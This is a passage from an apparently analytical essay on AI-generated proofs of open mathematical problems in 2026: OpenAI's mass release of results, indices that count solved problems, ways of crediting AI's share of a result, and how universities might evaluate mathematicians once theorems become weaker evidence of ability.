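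The missing prompts matter for judging the results as well as reproducing them. A prompt can contain a hint, such as which side of a conjecture to try or which method to use, and Gowers measured the difficulty of the unit distance proof by how many hints an expert would need. With only ten prompts for 372 problems, outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model usually had. Epoch AI had complained in September that AI companies disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive mathematical results.

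### Mathematicians' objections

On 7 October, the Association for Human Mathematics called the release "a demonstration of power" (AHM, 2026). It rejected OpenAI's claim to have advanced the subject, urged mathematicians to stop working with the company, and accused the company of ignoring the central point of AGMAI's advice. By contrast, Aaronson's post from the same day called 6 October one of the biggest days in mathematical history and said OpenAI had released the results on its advisers' recommendation.

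Each is right about a different part of the advice. AGMAI had asked companies not to test such problems on private models, and OpenAI openly declined. But AGMAI had also recommended that companies publish any significant results they did produce as soon as possible. Once the model had found the proofs, keeping them secret would have left people spending their careers on problems that OpenAI knew were solved. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

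The Association's claim that the release does not advance mathematics is too sweeping. Computer scientists had proved many theorems by assuming the Unique Games conjecture, and they no longer need that assumption. The Association has a stronger case against the publication model, which gave specialists hundreds of files at once with no human author to explain any of them.

Most of the signed reactions are less settled than either of these. Nicholas Williams wrote that mathematicians had certainly learned many new facts, but that the goal must always be human understanding. He was also sad to see the end of an era in which solving problems distinguished mathematicians from other people. Henry Bradford felt disoriented and worried that talented young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

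Wilton, the angriest of these, wrote that if OpenAI had wanted to destroy the mathematical community, this would have been a great way to go about it. In his view, open problems are a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and mathematicians gave them their value. He also objected that OpenAI named no authors, sent nothing to journals, and did not share how it had chosen the problems or how often it had failed.

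Some of these complaints are stronger than others. OpenAI did publish the number of attempts, so a rough failure rate was available. It had also given a reasonable explanation of its position on authorship in August, when it wrote that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof came about. But labeling a proof honestly does not meet the other expectations mathematicians have of authors. By the norms AGMAI describes, authors understand the argument, have checked it, and answer questions about it at seminars.

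### Raw research data and the Yang–Mills problem

OpenAI changed its approach on 26 October, when it released three more results. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that people still have to turn into scientific understanding. The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups to study each result. The experts recommended a different release strategy for each field.

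This describes an unread AI proof more accurately than "paper" or "preprint" does, and three results are much more manageable than 372. But OpenAI still chose the experts, while AGMAI wanted the mathematical community to lead the work of understanding.

One of the results, in harmonic analysis, bears on the Kakeya conjecture, about sets that contain a line segment in every direction. Another disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic puzzles are. Each puzzle has n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, and each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis is that any method needs a number of steps that grows like cⁿ, for some fixed c greater than 1. According to Aaronson, the new algorithm needs roughly

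exp(n / √log n)

steps. The square root grows so slowly that it is still only about 4 for a million variables, so the puzzles remain very hard in practice. The result has a different effect on other work than the Unique Games theorem, because many published limits on algorithms assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and those arguments have now lost their foundation.

The third result concerns the existence of quantum chromodynamics (the theory of quarks and the force that binds them) and of "completions" of the Standard Model of particle physics. Physicists use these theories to make very accurate predictions, but nobody had constructed them in four-dimensional spacetime with full mathematical rigor. The Yang–Mills prize problem is on a closely related subject.

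To solve the official prize problem, which Witten wrote with Arthur Jaffe, someone must construct a quantum Yang–Mills theory for each of an infinite family of possible symmetries, called compact simple gauge groups. They must then prove that each theory has a mass gap, meaning that every state other than empty space has at least some fixed positive energy.

Quantum chromodynamics uses only one of these symmetry groups, SU(3), and adds quarks, which the prize problem leaves out. A rigorous construction of it could supply methods for the first part of the problem, but a proof of existence alone would not establish a mass gap, even for SU(3). The Standard Model can't have a mass gap because it includes the photon, a massless particle whose energy can be arbitrarily small. A proof that these theories exist would therefore not meet the conditions for the Yang–Mills prize.

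## Counting solved problems to measure the pace

OpenAI picked the problems behind the 372 results in its October release, so those results can't show how fast mathematics as a whole is moving. Measuring that requires choosing problems without regard to who might solve them, and recording when each one is solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 2 December, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and counts the solutions among the top 100.

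The count for the previous six months was 32 solutions, more than for 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. The pace rose at least 70-fold, from at most 31 solutions in 34 years, or fewer than one a year, to a rate of 64 a year.

Random variation can't produce a jump like that. But such an index can still mislead, because its builder has to decide which problems matter, when a problem counts as solved, and how to treat overlapping problems.

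### Mentions, importance and fame

Counting mentions avoids the need for anyone to judge a problem's importance. Thousands of authors decided what to write about, most of them long before anyone knew which problems AI would solve. Many papers mention the Riemann hypothesis because they assume it, so its count reflects how much other mathematics depended on the answer.

Other mentions mean much less. An author may bring up a famous problem in the introduction to make a small result look relevant. Problems in large fields also have an advantage, since a question that everyone in a small specialty cares about can't get more mentions than the specialty has papers. Older problems have also had more time to be mentioned.

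The Collatz conjecture is one of the best-known open problems in mathematics because a child can understand it, yet little other mathematics depends on it. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 5, for example, gives 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

The number of times a problem was mentioned before it was solved can only measure what mathematicians expected from a solution. Thomas Bloom writes in commentary for Epoch AI that the true importance of a solution may take years or decades to become evident.

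### How ProofAtlas turns comparisons into a ranking

ProofAtlas is a website where AI agents work on open problems. Its *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by asking language models which of two problems is more important.

Comparing two problems is easier than giving each a score out of 100, but a list of verdicts isn't yet a ranking. A standard way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. Each problem has an unknown strength s, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is

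s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose judges prefer A to B in 8 comparisons out of 10, and B to C in 6 out of 10. The strengths that fit best make A four times as strong as B, and B one and a half times as strong as C. A is then six times as strong as C, so the model predicts that a judge would prefer A to C about 86% of the time, although nobody has compared them. Judges therefore don't have to compare all 809,628 possible pairs of the 1,273 problems in ProofAtlas's pool.

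We can use a bootstrap to check how secure the order is. We draw ten verdicts at random from the ten on each pair, allowing repeats, and fit the model again. Over many repetitions, C overtakes B in about 17% of the fits and ties with it in another 20%, while B overtakes A in fewer than 1%. We can be fairly sure that A comes first, but not whether B or C comes second. ProofAtlas refitted its own ranking 1,000 times, resampling the comparisons in groups, and warns that nearby ranks can be uncertain.

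The ranges show how much a rank depends on which comparisons went into the fit, but they can't reveal a bias that all the judges share. If every model overrates famous problems because it learned from the same literature, each new fit will repeat the mistake, and the ranges may be narrow around a wrong rank. Using several families of models helps only if they make different mistakes. ProofAtlas gives full weight to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, 0.95 to the Chinese GLM models and 0.90 to DeepSeek's, and describes these weights as modeling choices.

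ProofAtlas also counts fame as part of a problem's importance, along with its reach across fields and its practical impact. Close agreement between its ranking and a ranking by mentions would therefore be weak evidence that either one measures importance. Epoch AI's tiers depend on who would care about a solution, which is closer to what mathematicians mean by importance, but an expert has to judge every problem.

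Even with a perfect ranking, we would not know how to add up the solved problems. A plain count gives the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as the hundredth problem on the list. VibeMathed, a public catalogue of open problems that people have solved with AI, scores each problem by how much mathematicians cared about it before it was solved. The Riemann hypothesis defines the top of the scale at 100, the unit distance conjecture scores 40, and a typical Erdős problem scores 10. If we added these scores, ten typical Erdős problems would equal the Riemann hypothesis, and few number theorists would accept that.

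### One theorem that settles three problems

Problems on a list are often related, so one proof can settle several. A list of ten might contain seven unrelated problems and three related ones: the Riemann hypothesis, the same statement for all Dirichlet L-functions, and the claim that there are no Siegel zeros, which would be zeros of Dirichlet L-functions extremely close to 1. A proof of the second would settle all three.

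A proof of the second statement settles all three, because the zeta function is the simplest Dirichlet L-function and a zero close to 1 can't have real part ½. Suppose that people solved two of the seven unrelated problems in the last decade and an AI system proves the second statement this year.

| Counting rule | Problems on the list | Solved by people | Solved by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry counts | 10 | 2 | 3 |
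| The three related entries count as one | 8 | 2 | 1 |

AI is ahead under the first rule and behind under the second, although nothing has changed except the rule.

The three questions were actually settled in two stages. Leech and colleagues point out that the theorem about the zeta function in OpenAI's October release had already excluded Siegel zeros. Levent Alpöge and Claude's proof settled the other two questions in November. If we count the entries separately, October has one solution and November has two, but if we merge them, we have to choose a month for the single solution.

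Overlap alone can't explain the jump djbinder found. Even if every theorem had settled three entries, 32 solutions would have required at least 11 theorems in half a year, nearly three times the record for a full year. The comparison with 1992 to 2025 is less certain, because people may well have proved more than 11 such theorems in those 34 years.

Merging all logically connected problems would also be a mistake. The Riemann hypothesis was famous in its own right, and a proof for the zeta function alone would have been a historic result. ProofAtlas lets a special case or generalization have its own rank if it has independent standing. It groups very similar questions into families, one of which has five entries, but doesn't merge two families just because answering a question in one would answer a question in the other. It also checks whether large families are crowding the ranking, though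 belonging to a family doesn't change a problem's score.

### When a problem counts as solved

A chart of solutions per year needs a date for each solution. The proof of the Kepler conjecture could be dated to 1998, 2005 or 2014, depending on whether we count the announcement, the publication or the formal proof. Any of these dates is defensible, provided the chart uses the same rule for every solution.

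Even a consistent counting rule can create a false jump if the time it takes to check proofs changes. Suppose mathematicians find one important proof a year, and each takes four years to check. If computers cut the checking time to a day, mathematicians will accept the four proofs already waiting and the new one within a year. An index based on acceptance would show five solutions that year instead of one, though nobody was finding proofs any faster. Counting proofs by the date they are announced avoids this jump but includes claims that later fail.

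Epoch AI updates the headline chart for FrontierMath: Open Problems only after a mathematician has confirmed a solution, even if its checking program has already accepted it. ProofAtlas keeps doubtful cases separate. In its October edition, 11 of the 500 problems had a disputed claim and 6 had a claimed solution under review. Only 148 entries had a separately dated note on their status, so some of the others may have solutions that nobody has recorded.

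Recent counts are more likely to change than old ones, because readers have had decades to find mistakes in proofs from the 1990s. But it would take many mistakes to undo djbinder's finding. Even if a quarter of the 32 solutions were wrong, the remaining 24 would be six times the old record for a year.

Counts of solved problems leave out partial progress. ProofAtlas lists 243 of its 500 problems as open with some cases solved. It also publishes a theorem, checked in Lean, about the Collatz process. If a target number is not divisible by 3, at least x^0.90 of the whole numbers up to x eventually reach it, once x is large enough. The site compares this with a 2003 result, in which the exponent was 0.84. The Collatz conjecture is still open, so the improvement does not add to the count.

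### Grading how much of a result was AI's

A solved problem counts as progress in mathematics no matter who solved it, but measuring AI's progress requires knowing how much of the credit belongs to AI. djbinder describes the dozens of recent solutions as coming from AIs or from humans with heavy AI assistance, and these two kinds of solution support rather different claims about what AI can do.

VibeMathed uses three grades.

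| Grade | What AI contributed |
|---|---|
| AI-discovered | The central proof, construction or counterexample, which people then checked and wrote up |
| AI co-developed | Specific, essential steps in a proof led by people |
| AI-assisted | Help that mattered to a result led by people, such as building a search program |

The catalogue leaves out papers in which AI only edited text, drew figures or ran routine checks. Epoch AI labels its open problems more coarsely, with a single category for everything people and AI solved together.

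The share of results credited to AI can depend on which grades of involvement we count. Suppose that out of ten results AI discovered four, co-developed three, assisted with two, and had no part in one. AI's share is 40% if we count only discoveries, 70% if we add co-developed results, and 90% if we also add those it assisted with.

The unit distance disproof clearly belongs in the top category, because OpenAI's model produced the whole argument. The Riemann hypothesis is harder to grade. Only Alpöge knows exactly what he contributed, so any grade depends largely on his own account.

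One way to test a grade is to give the same problem to a newer model without human help. If the model solves it, the human contribution was probably not essential, at least for a model of that strength. The test is fair only if the solution appeared after the model's training data ended, which becomes harder to arrange once the proof has spread online.

### Whether AI mainly finds counterexamples

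After the unit distance result, Timothy Gowers suspected that machines are better suited to finding counterexamples than proofs. In late August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) classed AI's advances as either counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove or new applications of known techniques.

Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. They made up a similar share, 21%, of OpenAI's October release. If AI succeeded mainly by finding counterexamples, they should make up a larger share of its results than of people's.

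This is good evidence against the idea that AI depends on counterexamples unusually often. The difference is too small to show that AI finds them less often than people do. For example, if AI had solved 50 of the 300 problems, ten of them with counterexamples, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share of counterexamples would run from 10% to 34%.

The share also depends on how we identify counterexamples. *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports a rough search of the abstracts in the October release for words meaning "disproof" or "counterexample". The search found about 50 results, or 13% of the 372, while Leech and colleagues counted 78. Such a search can miss counterexamples because an abstract can describe a construction without using either word.

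A deeper difficulty with using counterexamples to tell whether AI searches or reasons is that a found object can prove or disprove a statement, depending on which way mathematicians had guessed. The Hadamard matrix of order 668 is a single found object, but it supports the conjecture that such matrices exist, so it is not a counterexample. The unit distance disproof is a counterexample, yet it relied on deep theorems.

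Counting also can't test the other half of the claim, that AI otherwise applies known techniques, because a proof adds one to the total whether its techniques are old or new. Even people who read the proof may disagree about whether its techniques are new, as they could over Claude's adaptation of Stepanov's method.

### Questions that are easy to put on a list

Problems must be stated precisely before their solutions can be counted. The index ProofAtlas, for example, requires each entry to be a specific mathematical question. Hilbert's call to develop the calculus of variations further would not qualify, however much good mathematics came of it. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) calls theorems, proofs and refutations the "countable part of mathematics".

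Number theory accounts for 117 of ProofAtlas's 500 problems, and applied and computational mathematics for only 8. We can't tell from the list whether this is because number theory has more important open problems or because number theorists have a longer tradition of posing conjectures in a single sentence.

A clear statement also makes a problem easier to attack with AI. The recipe in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026) is to find an open problem that a respected mathematician liked enough to write down, give a language model the link, add some encouragement, and wait an hour or two. Anderson calls a list of open problems "a bullseye painted on your field". If people aim their models at published lists, AI will have solved a larger share of the listed problems than of all the questions mathematicians have. The 32 solutions in the top 100 therefore don't show that AI has answered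 a third of what mathematicians want to know.

### What the index will show when most of the list is solved

djbinder compares mathematicians' shock with that of professional Go players after AlphaGo, the program that beat the best of them. Go players can go on competing with one another however strong the machines become, but a theorem stays proved. For an index, this means that the supply of points runs down.

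If solvers settle 32% of the remaining problems on a list of 100 every six months, they solve 32 in the first half-year, then 22, 15 and 10. The half-yearly count falls by more than two thirds within two years, although the solvers are as good as ever. The real decline would probably be steeper, because the easiest problems tend to be solved first. A falling count could therefore mean that AI had stopped improving, that the remaining problems were much harder, or that few were left.

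Refilling the list avoids this ceiling but changes what a point on the index represents. If the problem ranked 101st moves up to replace the Riemann hypothesis, solving it will add as much to the index as solving the Riemann hypothesis did. ProofAtlas publishes new editions of its ranking and keeps solved problems on record with their old ranks. The share of solved problems on such a list is a poor measure of progress because it starts again near zero with every edition. The number of problems replaced, and their old ranks, would be more informative.

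A ranking by mentions is slow to include new questions. A question that grows out of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis may turn out to be more important than anything left on the old list, but it will need years to collect enough mentions to qualify, and by then AI may have answered it. It would also be hard to use such an index to check Terence Tao's worry that good problems will become scarce, because a shortage of new problems would look the same as a delay in recognizing them.

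An index could instead record how long new questions stay open. It would need no fixed list, and it could include questions too recent to be famous. But it too would reach a limit once AI answered most new questions within a day, and mathematicians could raise or lower the figure by posing harder or easier questions.

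## Theorems as evidence of a mathematician's ability

Individual mathematicians are also judged by the problems they solve. Almost every doctoral thesis has a main theorem that the student must prove. Hiring committees and grant panels read lists of papers. Maryna Viazovska received a Fields Medal in 2022 for finding the densest way to pack equal spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. According to Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), proving theorems has been the main measure of mathematical achievement for decades.

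A published paper counts for more than an unpublished one because experts have judged it. Greiffenhagen, who interviewed editors of pure-mathematics journals, describes how they ask specialists for "quick opinions" on a result's importance before anyone checks whether it is correct. A hiring committee could therefore take a paper in a good journal as evidence that specialists found the theorem interesting and that the author was able to prove it. If AI proved the theorem, publication is still evidence that specialists found it interesting, but the author may not have been able to prove it.

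### How much a theorem reveals

Suppose a committee wants to know whether a candidate is excellent, and can see only whether the candidate has a strong result. Bayes' rule gives the effect of that evidence:

new odds = old odds × (share of excellent candidates with a strong result) / (share of ordinary candidates with one)

The shares in this example are invented.

| | Excellent candidates with a strong result | Ordinary candidates with one | Having one multiplies the odds by | Having none multiplies them by |
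|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60% | 5% | 12 | 0.42 |
| With AI | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.25 |

If one candidate in ten is excellent, the odds start at 1 to 9. Before AI, a strong result raised them to 12 to 9, a probability of 57%. With AI, it raises them only to 1.5 to 9, or 14%. The theorem may be as deep as before, but it is much weaker evidence of the candidate's ability because many ordinary candidates have one too.

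A longer list of papers doesn't solve this. Even if each result were independent evidence, a candidate would need seven of them to provide stronger evidence than a single result did before. But the results aren't independent, because someone who got one theorem from a model can get the next the same way.

The last column shows that having no strong result now counts *more* heavily against a candidate, because nearly every excellent candidate has one. Young mathematicians are therefore under more pressure to produce theorems, even though theorems are now weaker evidence of their ability.

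Reaching the 60% in the table would not take much skill. The model behind OpenAI's October release got some result on about 9% of the problems it tried. If a public model did as well and each attempt were independent, someone who gave it 30 problems would have a 94% chance of getting at least one result. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that each result costs $100 to $1,000. If failures cost the same, the 30 attempts would cost $3,000 to $30,000. Few doctoral students can afford that, so a strong result could also reflect a candidate's budget.

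### Bessis's argument about concepts and theorems

David Bessis left research more than 15 years ago and founded a machine-learning company. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, published in April 2026, he argues that mathematicians' most valuable work was introducing new concepts, but that for a long time "only theorems could put bread on the table".

Bessis's main example is his own career. The paper he considers his most innovative contains a theorem that took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding a language in which it was easy to state. He never submitted that paper to a journal. Instead he concentrated on a more tedious one, in which he used one of the new definitions to settle a classical conjecture about groups generated by reflections. That result made his reputation. He calls his conjecture-solving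 self "a social parasite of the much better mathematician" who wrote the definitions.

This system worked because people find theorems so hard to prove that they can usually make progress only by developing new concepts. Bessis quotes Peter Scholze, who says that nobody can find the right definitions by pure thought and that mathematicians need problems that force them to isolate a new idea. Bessis therefore compares a solved conjecture to a "cryptographic proof" of a new concept. Anyone could check the solution, but it was very hard to produce without the concept, much as only someone with a secret key can produce a valid digital signature. An AI proof passes the same check even if the person who submits it has had no new idea.

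Rewarding whoever proves something first can also discourage useful work. Volunteers had spent years formalizing Viazovska's theorems for Lean's library when the startup Math Inc built on their work and finished first, with about 200,000 lines of AI-written code. The code was correct but did not fit into the library. Someone still had to turn it into general, reusable definitions and lemmas, and whoever did so could no longer earn the prestige of being first.

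Bessis relies heavily on his own experience, and not everyone recognizes the culture he describes. A mathematics professor who commented on the essay wrote that colleagues seemed to care more about what people bring to their intellectual community. Bessis acknowledges that the old system made decisions less arbitrary and helped guard against nepotism, because a candidate's connections could not make a wrong proof correct. He wants mathematicians to revise how they evaluate one another, but he has no test to replace the theorem. He thinks they relied on theorems because the true value of mathematics is "ill-defined and intangible".

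In the same essay he imagined an AI company releasing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later, and called this the nuclear scenario. Bessis (2026), in *Beyond the theorem economy*, recalls that by mid-November he expected a proof as early as 2027 or 2028. Levent Alpöge announced one two days after Bessis gave a talk on the subject in Paris. Universities that need several years to change their hiring criteria will struggle to keep up.

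### Litt on what happens if the rewards stay the same

In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a future in which AI far surpasses people at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls. He first presented this scenario at a summit at OpenAI and stresses that it is not a prediction.

In his story, universities keep rewarding papers and solved conjectures although these are now "mispriced", so the best career strategy is to play "the slot machine for conjectures". A mathematician can ask a coding agent to pick the problems, solve them and check the work, and can produce several short papers a day. The mathematician develops no expertise, and hardly anyone reads the papers. By 2029, models also build theories and pose the questions, and it is unclear who engages with the results or trains the next generation.

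Some of this had already begun when Litt wrote. Three groups proved a conjecture of Uriel Feige at almost the same time and in very similar ways, and two of them disclosed that AI had found the proof. Several colleagues told Litt that they would no longer discuss unfinished work, because a model could reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas. These are anecdotes, like Auffinger's, but the two mathematicians describe the same fear. The later stages of Litt's story are much more speculative, and they depend on nobody changing the incentives in the meantime.

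Outright fraud could become easier too. Paper mills are groups that write fake research papers and sell them to scientists. *A new type of paper mill* (Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) cites an estimate that they account for at least 2% of submissions across the sciences. The essay warns that a mill could train one AI system to recognize important mathematical questions and use others to answer some of them. The mill would then have real theorems to sell, and a referee could not detect the fraud by checking the proofs, because only the claim of authorship would be false.

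Litt (2026) took a more hopeful view in *A beginning for mathematics*, which appeared a month after *The End of Mathematics*. He thinks mathematicians aim to produce and understand good mathematics and to produce good mathematicians, and that proving theorems was only a way of putting these goals into practice. He warns against rewarding mathematicians instead for whatever AI still does relatively badly, such as building theories, asking questions or writing explanations. Models improve much faster than universities change their rules, so a new criterion might be obsolete before the first candidates have prepared for it.

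Litt would rather protect the activities through which people come to understand mathematics. He mentions seminars where people learn a subject together, chance conversations, and students who knock on a professor's door. These are hard to fake and need few resources where they already exist. But a hiring committee elsewhere can't observe them, and a student in a large, lively department has many more opportunities for them than one in a small department.

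### What the October summit recommended

The Harvard summit that produced the October report brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry on 22 and 23 October. Harvard CMSA recommends that departments stop placing primary value on the first proof of a result, especially when AI tools can produce it with little work. Deep expertise should remain central to hiring and promotion, but committees should accept more kinds of evidence for it. The report lists many, including:

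- broad and deep knowledge of mathematics
- new questions, conjectures and research directions
- explanations that simplify a proof or reveal new structure, including readable versions of important AI proofs
- formal proofs and the maintenance of shared libraries
- new ways of using AI in mathematics
- community leadership

Applicants might submit statements about how they communicate, explanatory videos or other evidence of their writing for different audiences. The participants want departments to add the new criteria to their hiring rubrics and use them in graduate admissions.

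Many of these activities deserve credit because they are useful. Someone who turns an unreadable proof into a good paper has helped every later reader, whether or not AI wrote some of the sentences. But useful work isn't necessarily good evidence of ability. A model can draft explanations, conjectures and formal proofs, so an impressive portfolio of them could become as uninformative as a list of theorems. A committee can judge how useful the work is from the finished product, but it has to talk to the candidate to find out what they understand.

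A communication statement is especially easy to fake because it is short and its subject is predictable. A video is a little harder to fake, but a candidate can still read from a script that AI wrote. Videos also show a candidate's accent, age and appearance to people who might otherwise have read only the papers. If watching them adds 20 minutes for each of 300 applicants, a committee member needs another 100 hours. Harvard CMSA acknowledges that the changes may temporarily increase the burden on faculty.

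Some of the recommendations would protect young researchers. The report recommends that departments value independent proofs and meaningful partial progress even when AI-generated work overlaps with them. This would help a student who spent three years on a problem and then found it solved in OpenAI's October release. The report also suggests letting applicants leave future plans out of their research statements. This would presumably reduce the risk that a reader takes an idea and uses a model to finish it first, but it would also hide some of the best evidence of whether a candidate can choose good problems.

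For papers by large groups, Harvard CMSA suggests listing each person's role, as laboratory scientists do. If the roles are not clearly separate, the authors should collectively understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims, even if Lean or an AI system has checked them. However, anyone can invent a role, so the list's reliability depends on the people who sign it.

*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes almost the opposite treatment of independent work. Evaluators would subtract everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand, and give credit for what remains, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a concept. One clear advantage is that authors gain nothing by hiding their use of AI. But what counts as reproducible changes with every new model. A student might get full credit for a proof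 in spring and none for it when applying for jobs in autumn, so the summit's rule is much fairer to people at the start of their careers.

### Talks, discussion and oral examination

In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT call for an end to the "ownership culture", in which a mathematician's standing depends on priority and a publication record. They would replace it with "intellectual agency", by which they mean deep understanding, judgment, vision, communication and care for a shared mathematical culture. To recognize these qualities, departments would rely less on papers and more on sustained mathematical interaction, including talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and collaborative work.

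Even mathematicians who like this idea disagree about how much of the old culture can be given up. WebWire's *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* reports an exchange at MIT in November. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University said it shouldn't matter who is first. Michael Hopkins of Harvard replied that people will still want to be pioneers, and Kra answered that they could be pioneers in explaining how a proof came about.

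In *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, Glickenstein (2026) describes what an oral examiner can ask. The examiner can ask what breaks if we drop one of a definition's conditions, or what the main idea of a proof is. The examiner can also ask the student to diagnose and repair a failed argument, or to give examples at the boundary of a theorem's hypotheses. A student might state that every continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, including the end points, attains its maximum. If the examiner then asked for an example that only just falls outside the theorem, the student could leave out the end points and consider f(x) = x, which gets as close to 1 as we like but never reaches it. A student who had only memorized a proof might not be able to answer.

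This kind of evidence can be imperfect and still be better than a paper. If 80% of excellent candidates and 20% of ordinary ones did well in such an examination (again, invented figures), a good performance would multiply the odds that a candidate is excellent by 4. In the earlier example, a strong result multiplied those odds by 12 before AI and by 1.5 with it.

Examining each applicant individually takes a lot of time. If three examiners together spent an hour with each of 300 applicants, they would need a combined 900 hours, compared with 30 for a shortlist of ten. But the committee would still have to choose the ten, probably from papers and letters, so candidates with fewer theorems might never get the chance to show what they understand.

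Oral examinations can also be unfair in ways that papers are not. They can't be anonymous, whereas First Proof's organizers hid the identities of the AI systems. Examiners may also prefer people who think quickly, speak fluent English or remind them of themselves. A written proof gives an outsider a better chance. Wouter van Doorn, an amateur, won Terence Tao over to his argument about an Erdős problem entirely in a comment section.

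Departments could limit the bias by giving all candidates the same unfamiliar proof to read and having each examiner record a score before discussing it with the others. Glickenstein also suggests testing how well students read mathematics in real time. Coaching would still help, and students at wealthy departments would get more of it, but students can't easily rehearse answers to follow-up questions about a proof they haven't seen.

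Doctoral programs are a more promising place to start, because examiners have fewer students and supervisors see them for years. Twenty-four mathematicians met at Harvard on 17 and 18 September to discuss doctoral education and AI (Harvard CMSA, *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI*, 2026). Tang and Zhao report that the group recommended more in-person written and oral assessment, and training students to use AI tools in research (*Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI’s Role in Research and Teaching*, 2026).

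The two recommendations belong together because, if students use AI for parts of a thesis, the thesis no longer shows what they can do alone, so the examination must show it. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) likewise argues that departments must look beyond mathematical output to recognize expertise, and describes doctoral training as an apprenticeship that can pass expertise on. A supervisor who has worked with a student for five years can tell how good the student is without a theorem. Other departments have to rely on the supervisor's letter, which gives an advantage to students of famous supervisors.

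The participants in the September summit came from 13 well-known research universities in the United States and Canada. They heard from a panel of graduate students and postdocs, none of whom are on the list of participants. Small departments with heavy teaching loads may find the advice harder to follow, though the participants' backgrounds don't make it wrong.

### Mathematicians who decline to use AI

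Some mathematicians avoid AI in their research, and colleagues have begun to call them "AI vegans". Lorenzo Riva, a lecturer at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications, told Tang and Zhao that he avoids it largely because models might plagiarize his work. Tomer Schlank, a Harvard professor, finds AI most useful for searching the literature and coding, but has serious ethical concerns about using it to solve problems. Michał Szachniewicz, also at Harvard, uses it to tidy lecture notes but prefers to discuss mathematics with people.

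Harvard CMSA recommends keeping opportunities for contributions that don't depend on AI. In Germany, Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom write in *AI and Mathematical Research* (2026) that nobody should be disadvantaged solely for refusing to use particular AI systems, especially commercial ones. They add that taking part in mathematics internationally must not depend on access to paid systems. Etingof and Gerovitch respect the choice to avoid AI but warn that "there is no button to opt out" of the wider change.

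A committee could treat these mathematicians unfairly without meaning to. Suppose it gives a candidate who has never used AI a 50% chance of being excellent, then learns that the candidate has no strong result. Using the invented figures from earlier, that chance falls to 30% by the pre-AI standard, which is the right one for this candidate. It falls to 20% if the committee judges everyone by the new standard.

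A candidate who proves a strong theorem without AI should get more credit for it, since such a theorem is still as good a sign of ability as it used to be. But a committee can't easily verify that someone worked without AI. If it gave extra credit for saying so, candidates who had used AI would have a reason to say the same. Oral examinations are fairer, because they show what candidates can do without AI whether or not they normally use it.

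### What has changed so far

Most of these proposals are still only advice. Tang and Zhao report one rule change, in which several of Harvard's introductory mathematics courses introduced tech-free policies for classes and sections this fall. These policies affect how undergraduates learn but do not directly affect who gets a job or a degree.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), a group of researchers in symplectic geometry insist that mathematicians must decide which questions are important and must never leave a machine to judge whether a result is interesting. They describe their recommendations as "only advice".

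In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements of how authors used AI. He opens the essay with one, saying that he used a model to find and check facts, recall words and prepare the bibliography, but wrote all of the text himself. Such statements take authors little effort and would help honest readers. But editors can rarely check them, and authors will be tempted to leave things out if committees give less credit for work that involved AI.

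Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, describes a new website where mathematicians can examine, correct and attribute AI-generated results, and eventually validate them. Attribution is difficult because one person may choose the problem and write hundreds of prompts while a model writes the proof. The site would host this work, but it will need a great deal of experts' time, which it can't supply. The October summit left publication for a future meeting.

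Young mathematicians can't wait long for these decisions. Two days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Ken Ono, who had left academia for the startup Axiom Math, spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that he told them they might be graduating into a profession that no longer exists, and that many were angry and frustrated. Some of the students had presumably chosen their thesis problems years earlier, when a good theorem was still the best way to get a job.

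In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Amit Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, asks hiring committees to rewrite their job listings for the current hiring season, name the activities they expect to remain valuable, and give those activities real weight. Departments could do this immediately and with very little effort, and it would help candidates decide whether to spend the next months on another theorem or on explaining one. A committee could still be wrong about which activities will remain valuable, as Litt fears, but applicants would know which ones it had chosen.

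*The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) proposes that mathematicians should have to show excellent communication skills and a continuing contribution to human understanding. Such criteria are easier to announce than to apply. The paper points out that the coming hiring seasons will test whether committees apply them, because everyone will be able to see who got the jobs and infer what the committees valued.

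## Whether solving problems is the same as progress

Much of the current advice on judging mathematicians rests on the view that understanding matters more than theorems. Mathematicians were already arguing about this view in the early 1990s, when they feared that their colleagues were proving too little.

### Rigor, credit and an abandoned field

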